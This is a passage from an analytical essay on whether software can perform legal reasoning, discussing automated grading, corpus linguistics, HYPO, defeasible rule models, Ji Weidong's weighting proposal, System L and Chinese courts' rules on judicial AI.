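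The nearest substitute for a proof checker is agreement among experts, and it may be possible to automate some of their judgments. Salinas (2026) had experts compare language models' and law professors' answers to questions that often had no single correct answer. The experts flagged 3.53 per cent of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.06 per cent of the professors'. A separate model could reproduce the experts' preferences well enough to grade other models.

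*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found the opposite about automatic grading. Its researchers gave older models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, in which candidates write a judgment. GPT-4.1 did best, with 37 out of 100, and one comment on its answer was "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the human ones. Newer models would probably score higher, and writing a judgment is harder than answering a student's question. But even a grader that always agrees with lawyers would reject a new argument that they do not approve of yet.

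Staub filled a gap without a proof checker, so the lack of one does not show that a machine cannot do the same. It does make a good proposal slow to confirm, and it gives developers less to train models on. German courts took up Staub's idea over the following years, and the legislature wrote a general rule on breach of duty into the Code only in 2002. If a model solved Staub's problem today, that would prove little, because its training data contains the solution. A fairer test would use a gap that is still open and ask lawyers to assess the proposals without knowing who wrote them.

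Lei might answer that this would still not be "real" gap-filling, because only a court can make a rule for the case. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann similarly suggests on the blog The Laboratorium that any computer can put words on a page, but that making them a legitimate act of interpretation takes something more. That may be right, but then the obstacle is that algorithms lack authority, and no benchmark could confirm or refute that.

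### What word counts can settle

Lei concedes in the abstract that corpus linguistics, which studies word use in large bodies of text, has given legal methodology new sources of information and new ways of working. Lei concludes that algorithms and legal methods should strengthen each other.

The US Supreme Court used a simple version of this technique in 1998, in *Muscarello v. United States*. A statute added a prison term for anyone who "carries a firearm" during a drug crime, and Frank Muscarello had a gun in the locked glove compartment of a truck. Justice Stephen Breyer searched newspaper databases for sentences containing "carry", "vehicle" and "weapon", and found that perhaps a third of them referred to carrying guns in a vehicle. The search showed that people use the word this way, but it could not show that Congress had. Four of the nine justices thought the statute meant carrying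 a gun on one's person.

Counts of how a word is used can also mislead when the thing described is rare. Newspapers may seldom call hydrochloric acid a weapon because few robbers use it. Even a perfect count would not settle whether the rule on armed robbery is about certain kinds of object or about danger to the victim, which the court must decide before it can rule on acid. Nor could anyone derive the 30 per cent guideline for contract penalties from sentences containing "excessive", however many they collected.

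Some judges now consult language models when interpreting legal texts. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Kieffaber (2026) compares the opinion to the computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess, although the model's answer did not determine the result.

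A chatbot's answer is weaker evidence than a corpus search. The other side can repeat Breyer's search and read the sentences, but a chatbot gives a conclusion without showing the uses of the word that led to it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that models' interpretations were unstable and did not match human judgments well. Pruss and Allen reject the hope that such answers will make judging more objective in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. A judge still chooses which model to ask and how to word the question, and those choices are harder to see than a disputed step in an argument.

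*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* compares formalisations, which seems closer to the cooperation Lei has in mind. The software finds a case, perhaps one no lawyer had thought of, on which plausible readings of a provision diverge. The lawyers then have to argue for one of the readings.

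## What would make a machine's output legal reasoning?

Whether software could join lawyers in arguing for one reading of a rule depends on what counts as legal reasoning. Lei treats judging as an activity of giving reasons, which suggests a standard but does not spell it out. There are five plausible conditions:

- The output states a rule and facts from which the result follows. This is internal justification, which Lei requires.
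- The output defends the rule, its interpretation and the facts. This is external justification, which Lei also requires.
- The result changes when a legally relevant fact changes, and not otherwise. This is a reconstruction from Lei's point that only a legal reason, and not a mere regularity, supports a generalisation.
- The output answers objections. This comes from argumentation theory, although Lei's picture of legal argument as a dialogue implies it too.
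- Someone with authority takes responsibility for the output. This is a reconstruction from the way Chinese courts regulate AI.

The first four conditions concern what a system produces, regardless of how it works inside. *On the Behavioral Structure of Legal Reasoning* (2025) also holds that we should assess legal reasoning by its external part. It links older, rule-based AI with justification and neural networks with discovery. That may describe how the two kinds of system work, but a neural network can still produce a written justification.

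### Changing one fact

In the contract penalty case, a tester can replace the flood at the supplier's factory with a sale of the goods to a higher bidder. The loss and the penalty in the contract stay the same, but if the supplier sold the goods in bad faith, a court should normally leave the penalty at 180,000 yuan under the Supreme People's Court's interpretation.

A tester can also vary the loss. The penalty is exactly 30 per cent above the loss when the loss is about 138,500 yuan, so a system that follows the guideline should treat losses of 130,000 and 145,000 yuan differently. Its answer should stay the same if the tester only moves the supplier to another town.

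However, the condition is too strict as it stands. If the buyer proves 20,000 yuan of lost profit, the loss rises to 120,000 yuan, but the penalty is still 50 per cent above it. The court may still reduce the penalty even though a legally relevant fact has changed. The argument has to use the new figure, but the result needs to change only if the stated reasons imply that it should.

A good predictor could pass this test without giving any reasons, so passing is not enough. The tester also has to know which facts matter. The interpretation does not define bad faith, and some economists would defend the supplier's sale as an efficient breach, because the goods went to the customer who valued them more. So whether the result should change is itself a legal question.

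### Programs that produce arguments

In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed HYPO, a program that argued about trade secrets by comparing cases. Suppose an engineer takes a design to a competitor. HYPO describes the dispute by factors that favour one side or the other. A confidentiality agreement favours the former employer, for example, and the employer's having shown the design to outsiders favours the engineer. It then works as follows:

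1. It finds past cases that share factors with the new one and ranks them by how much they share.
2. For the employer, it cites the closest case that an employer won.
3. For the engineer, it points out differences, for instance that the earlier employer had shown the design to nobody, and cites a case that went the other way.
4. For the employer, it looks for differences between that case and the new one.

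HYPO can also suggest hypothetical facts that would strengthen or weaken a side. It therefore answers objections and responds to relevant facts. But it does not derive a result from a rule, and it leaves open which side should win. People also have to choose the factors and decide which side each one favours, which is a good part of the legal work. Wang Bin and Zhao Ze (2024), in *基于案例推理的法律人工智能建模*, reconstruct HYPO with patterns from argumentation theory because they think traditional logic cannot easily express how a better argument can override a conclusion drawn from one case.

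Other programs start from rules. They treat legal conclusions as defeasible, meaning that a conclusion stands until an exception defeats it. In the notation that Feng Mingkun uses, the penalty rule would look like this:

reduction ← excessive penalty ∧ request ∧ ⟨no bad faith⟩

Someone must prove the first two elements, but the one in angle brackets holds unless someone refutes it. So the supplier must show that the penalty is excessive but need not begin by proving its own good faith. The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor drew this distinction, and Feng Mingkun cites a 2022 article in which Lei used it to describe legal reasoning in the age of AI. Lei evidently still accepts some use of formal models of legal argument, despite having doubts about calculation.

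Feng Mingkun works through a dispute over an inheritance:

1. A son claims part of his dead father's estate under the rule that children inherit. The conclusion is that he inherits.
2. A friend who nursed the father, and who also has a claim to part of the estate, proves that the son seriously abused him. Under Article 1125 of the Civil Code, this defeats the son's claim.
3. The son proves that he has repented and that his father forgave him in writing. This is an exception to the exception, so he inherits after all.

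In ordinary deductive logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but here each new fact reverses the result, as new evidence can in court. Feng Mingkun argues that the original rule can't include every exception because nobody can list them all in advance.

The case is harder for the model if the son hit his father but it is unclear whether the abuse was "serious". In Feng Mingkun's design, the listener then asks how and how often the son did it and what evidence there is, and accepts or rejects the answers. The program organises the questions, but the judge still decides what counts as serious. A defeasible model derives its result, responds to relevant facts and handles the objections that people have given it, but it can defend its premises only with material that people supply.

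Wei Bin (2022), in *法律论证人工智能研究的非形式逻辑转向*, explains what answering objections involves. Following the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, Wei requires that an argument be open to challenge, that the burden of proof be able to shift, and that a party be able to withdraw a conclusion. Each type of argument also has its own critical questions. If an engineer testifies that the flood stopped the factory, the buyer can ask whether the engineer is a reliable expert, whether floods and factories are the engineer's field, whether the testimony implies that production stopped, whether the engineer is honest, and whether other evidence supports the claim.

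A language model can produce such questions and answer them. But it should withdraw a conclusion only when an objection is good, and a model that withdraws its conclusion after every objection is no better at this than one that never does. Models have abandoned correct verdicts because of a mere cue.

### Can software weigh principles?

Defeasible models work well when one rule clearly overrides another, but legal principles often conflict without a fixed order. In *人工智能时代的法律议论*, Ji Weidong (2019), a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposed making argument over such conflicts computable too. He feared that algorithms would fix in advance what the parties could argue about, and wanted software designed to leave room for argument.

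The proposal begins with a protocol based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. It sets out the moves each side can make, such as claiming, conceding, citing a rule, rebutting and withdrawing. A catalogue then supplies general premises. Ji reproduces a list of 64 by the German theorist Gerhard Struck, which includes "later law repeals earlier law" and the advice to draw lots when something cannot be divided. The software would also score each value at stake and combine the scores using weights. In civil cases, these values might be fairness, impartiality, speed and economy.

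One way to find the weights is to draw a network in which lines join related premises. In Ji's example of six premises, here called A to F, C has four links while D and E have three each, so C ranks first. If a premise's score is instead the sum of its neighbours' link counts, C scores 8 and D and E score 9 each. Ji repeats the calculation until the scores should have settled, and reports 0.89 for C and 1 for D and E. The 0.89 appears to be a mistake, because the next round puts C back in front and further rounds eventually bring all three level.

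So the ranking depends on the method and on when one stops, neither of which has anything to do with law. Even a stable ranking would measure only how well connected a premise is, and a court would still have to explain why the better-connected premise ought to prevail. Ji also suggests counting how often principles appear in judgments, the press and online debate, but such counts are the kind of regularities that Lei distinguishes from reasons. Feng Mingkun similarly objects that scoring values only links preset inputs to possible outputs.

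Ji's protocol would help a system answer objections, and the catalogue would give it premises to cite. The weights lack a defence, though Ji does want legal experts to supervise the system. Wen Rong (2025), in *法律解释的算法驱动及其应用规范*, is more cautious and would use algorithms only as an optional aid for finding and weighing arguments about interpretation.

### The System L design

In *System L*, Li, Feng and Ng (2026) offer a more detailed but still unbuilt design. It follows a scheme that law students learn: issue, rule, application, conclusion. In their main example, a driver doing 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone turns left and hits someone pushing an e-bike over a crossing on a green signal. A shallow system would apply the rule that protects pedestrians because the person is on foot.

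System L would first determine whether this person is legally a pedestrian. It would then find the national standard, under which an e-bike counts as a non-motor vehicle only if its maximum design speed is 25 km/h or less. This one's plate lists 28 km/h, so the system would class the person as the operator of a motor vehicle and assign 70 percent of the liability to the driver and 30 percent to that person. It would arrange the steps in a tree, so a reader could see which fact and rule support each conclusion. If the pedestrian signal had been red, an exception could change the division to 50 to 50.

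As described, the design derives its result and responds to relevant facts, and its exceptions deal with some objections. It does less to defend its premises. The speed standard classifies the e-bike, but treating someone walking beside it as its operator requires a further argument. No rule in the tree explains why the driver bears 70 per cent rather than 60. For questions of policy, Li and colleagues would give social objectives "indicative weights", which raises the same difficulty as Ji's scores.

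Another of their examples unintentionally shows that an argument can have a complete structure and still be unsound. In the case, a COVID-19 lockdown made a music festival impossible, but the worked analysis excuses the organiser because a natural disaster destroyed the venue. Although the analysis has an issue, a rule, an application and a conclusion, it relies on facts that are not in the case.

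### Who has to take responsibility?

In its 2022 opinions on judicial AI, the Supreme People's Court forbids AI to replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology advances, and leaves responsibility with the judge. Jia Yu (2024), in *论数字法院*, likewise insists that judges must remain the decision-makers at every stage of digital courts' development.

Taking responsibility for a decision is necessary for judging but not for reasoning about law. A professor who publishes an argument about a penalty and a student who answers an exam question are both reasoning about law, although neither can order anyone to pay. A judge can also sign an order, and so take responsibility for it, without giving reasons.

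A weaker kind of responsibility seems to be part of reasoning, because people who assert something in an argument commit themselves to defending or withdrawing it. Wei describes dialogue software that records these commitments for each side. A program can therefore follow the rules of commitment even if it has no reputation to lose when it is wrong.

Even if a judge is responsible for the result, it may not be fully law. In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery asks whether law that AI writes or substantially shapes can be legitimate even if the AI reproduces human legal reasoning perfectly. Avery calls this the "hard" problem and counts accountability among the "easy" ones, which we can at least imagine solving. Avery examines arguments based on law's deliberative character, its reliance on first-person moral judgment, and evidence that people see law as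 less authoritative when a machine wrote it.

The evidence about attitudes is the weakest of these, since attitudes may change and do not settle how much authority the law ought to have. The argument from deliberation is better, but its strength depends on what the judge does. Law clerks have long drafted opinions for judges, and a clerk's draft becomes a judgment when the court adopts it. A judge who works through the grounds before adopting a machine's draft has deliberated. If the judge merely signs it, nobody may have deliberated, whereas a clerk would at least have deliberated while writing the draft. Similarly, if a finding of bad faith requires a moral judgment, the judge has to make that judgment personally.

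### Functionalism and normativism

In the January 2026 article, Lei moves from individual judgments to the purpose of courts. On Lei's account, functionalists see law as an instrument, evaluate it by its results and treat adjudication as a form of social governance. Normativists think courts should apply the law, and they give priority to rights.

Lei finds that the two sides disagree about knowledge, values and power. The disagreement about knowledge is between calculation from data and argument, and the one about values is the old conflict between efficiency and fairness, now applied to digital technology. They disagree about power because technology can strengthen the courts but can also distort the power they exercise.

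Ma Changshan (2020), in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度*, describes a system in Shanghai that compares a judge's draft with judgments in similar cases. If the judge insists on an unusual result, the system sends the draft to the head of the division for discussion. This may catch mistakes, but it also puts pressure on a judge who has good reasons to differ. Ma adds that turning rules into code is a chance to rewrite them, and that few lawyers, academics or members of the public take part.

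Lei concludes that normativism should be the basis and functionalism the instrument, rather than simply choosing one view over the other. Applying this formula requires a way to decide which tasks a court may delegate. A reasonable reconstruction is that a court may delegate a task as long as the parties can still contest, before a judge, every reason that decides the case.

On this reading, software may transcribe hearings, find statutes, calculate the loss from invoices and draft a judgment on grounds the judge has already settled. It may also flag similar cases, as long as the parties can dispute the similarity. Yang recommends a formal procedure for doing so. The 0.87 probability of a reduction could support a settlement offer that both parties are free to refuse. But the judge must decide whether the supplier acted in bad faith and how far to reduce the penalty.

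A functionalist would want to delegate more to machines. One judge has limited experience, whereas Ma reports that the Shanghai system's sentencing model for theft learned from 300,000 cases. Ma suggests that such a model can pool the wisdom of many judges because their individual errors cancel out. The parties may also prefer a fairly good decision this week to a well-reasoned one next year. If giving reasons is valuable only because it makes people accept decisions or helps courts avoid mistakes, courts could stop giving them where something else serves those purposes better.

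The argument about pooled experience is weaker than it looks, because errors cancel out only if they are largely independent. If most courts have misread a statute in the same way, the model will learn that misreading. Ma thinks judges' shared training protects them from common biases, but shared training can also spread a mistake. Ma does recognise that an algorithm's errors spread further than one judge's.

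The claim that reasons are only instruments is harder to answer, and the case of the supplier who sold to a higher bidder shows how it could affect a ruling. A functionalist might welcome the sale and cut the penalty to 100,000 yuan, since the buyer would then be no worse off and the goods would have gone where they were worth more. A normativist would reply that the buyer had a right to delivery and to the agreed penalty, and that courts generally should not help a party that acted in bad faith. The functionalist could respond that the power to reduce penalties already limits contractual rights for policy reasons. That is true, but the legislature chose that policy and the Supreme People's Court set limits on it. A court that ignores those limits because it expects better results still has to explain why it is entitled to.
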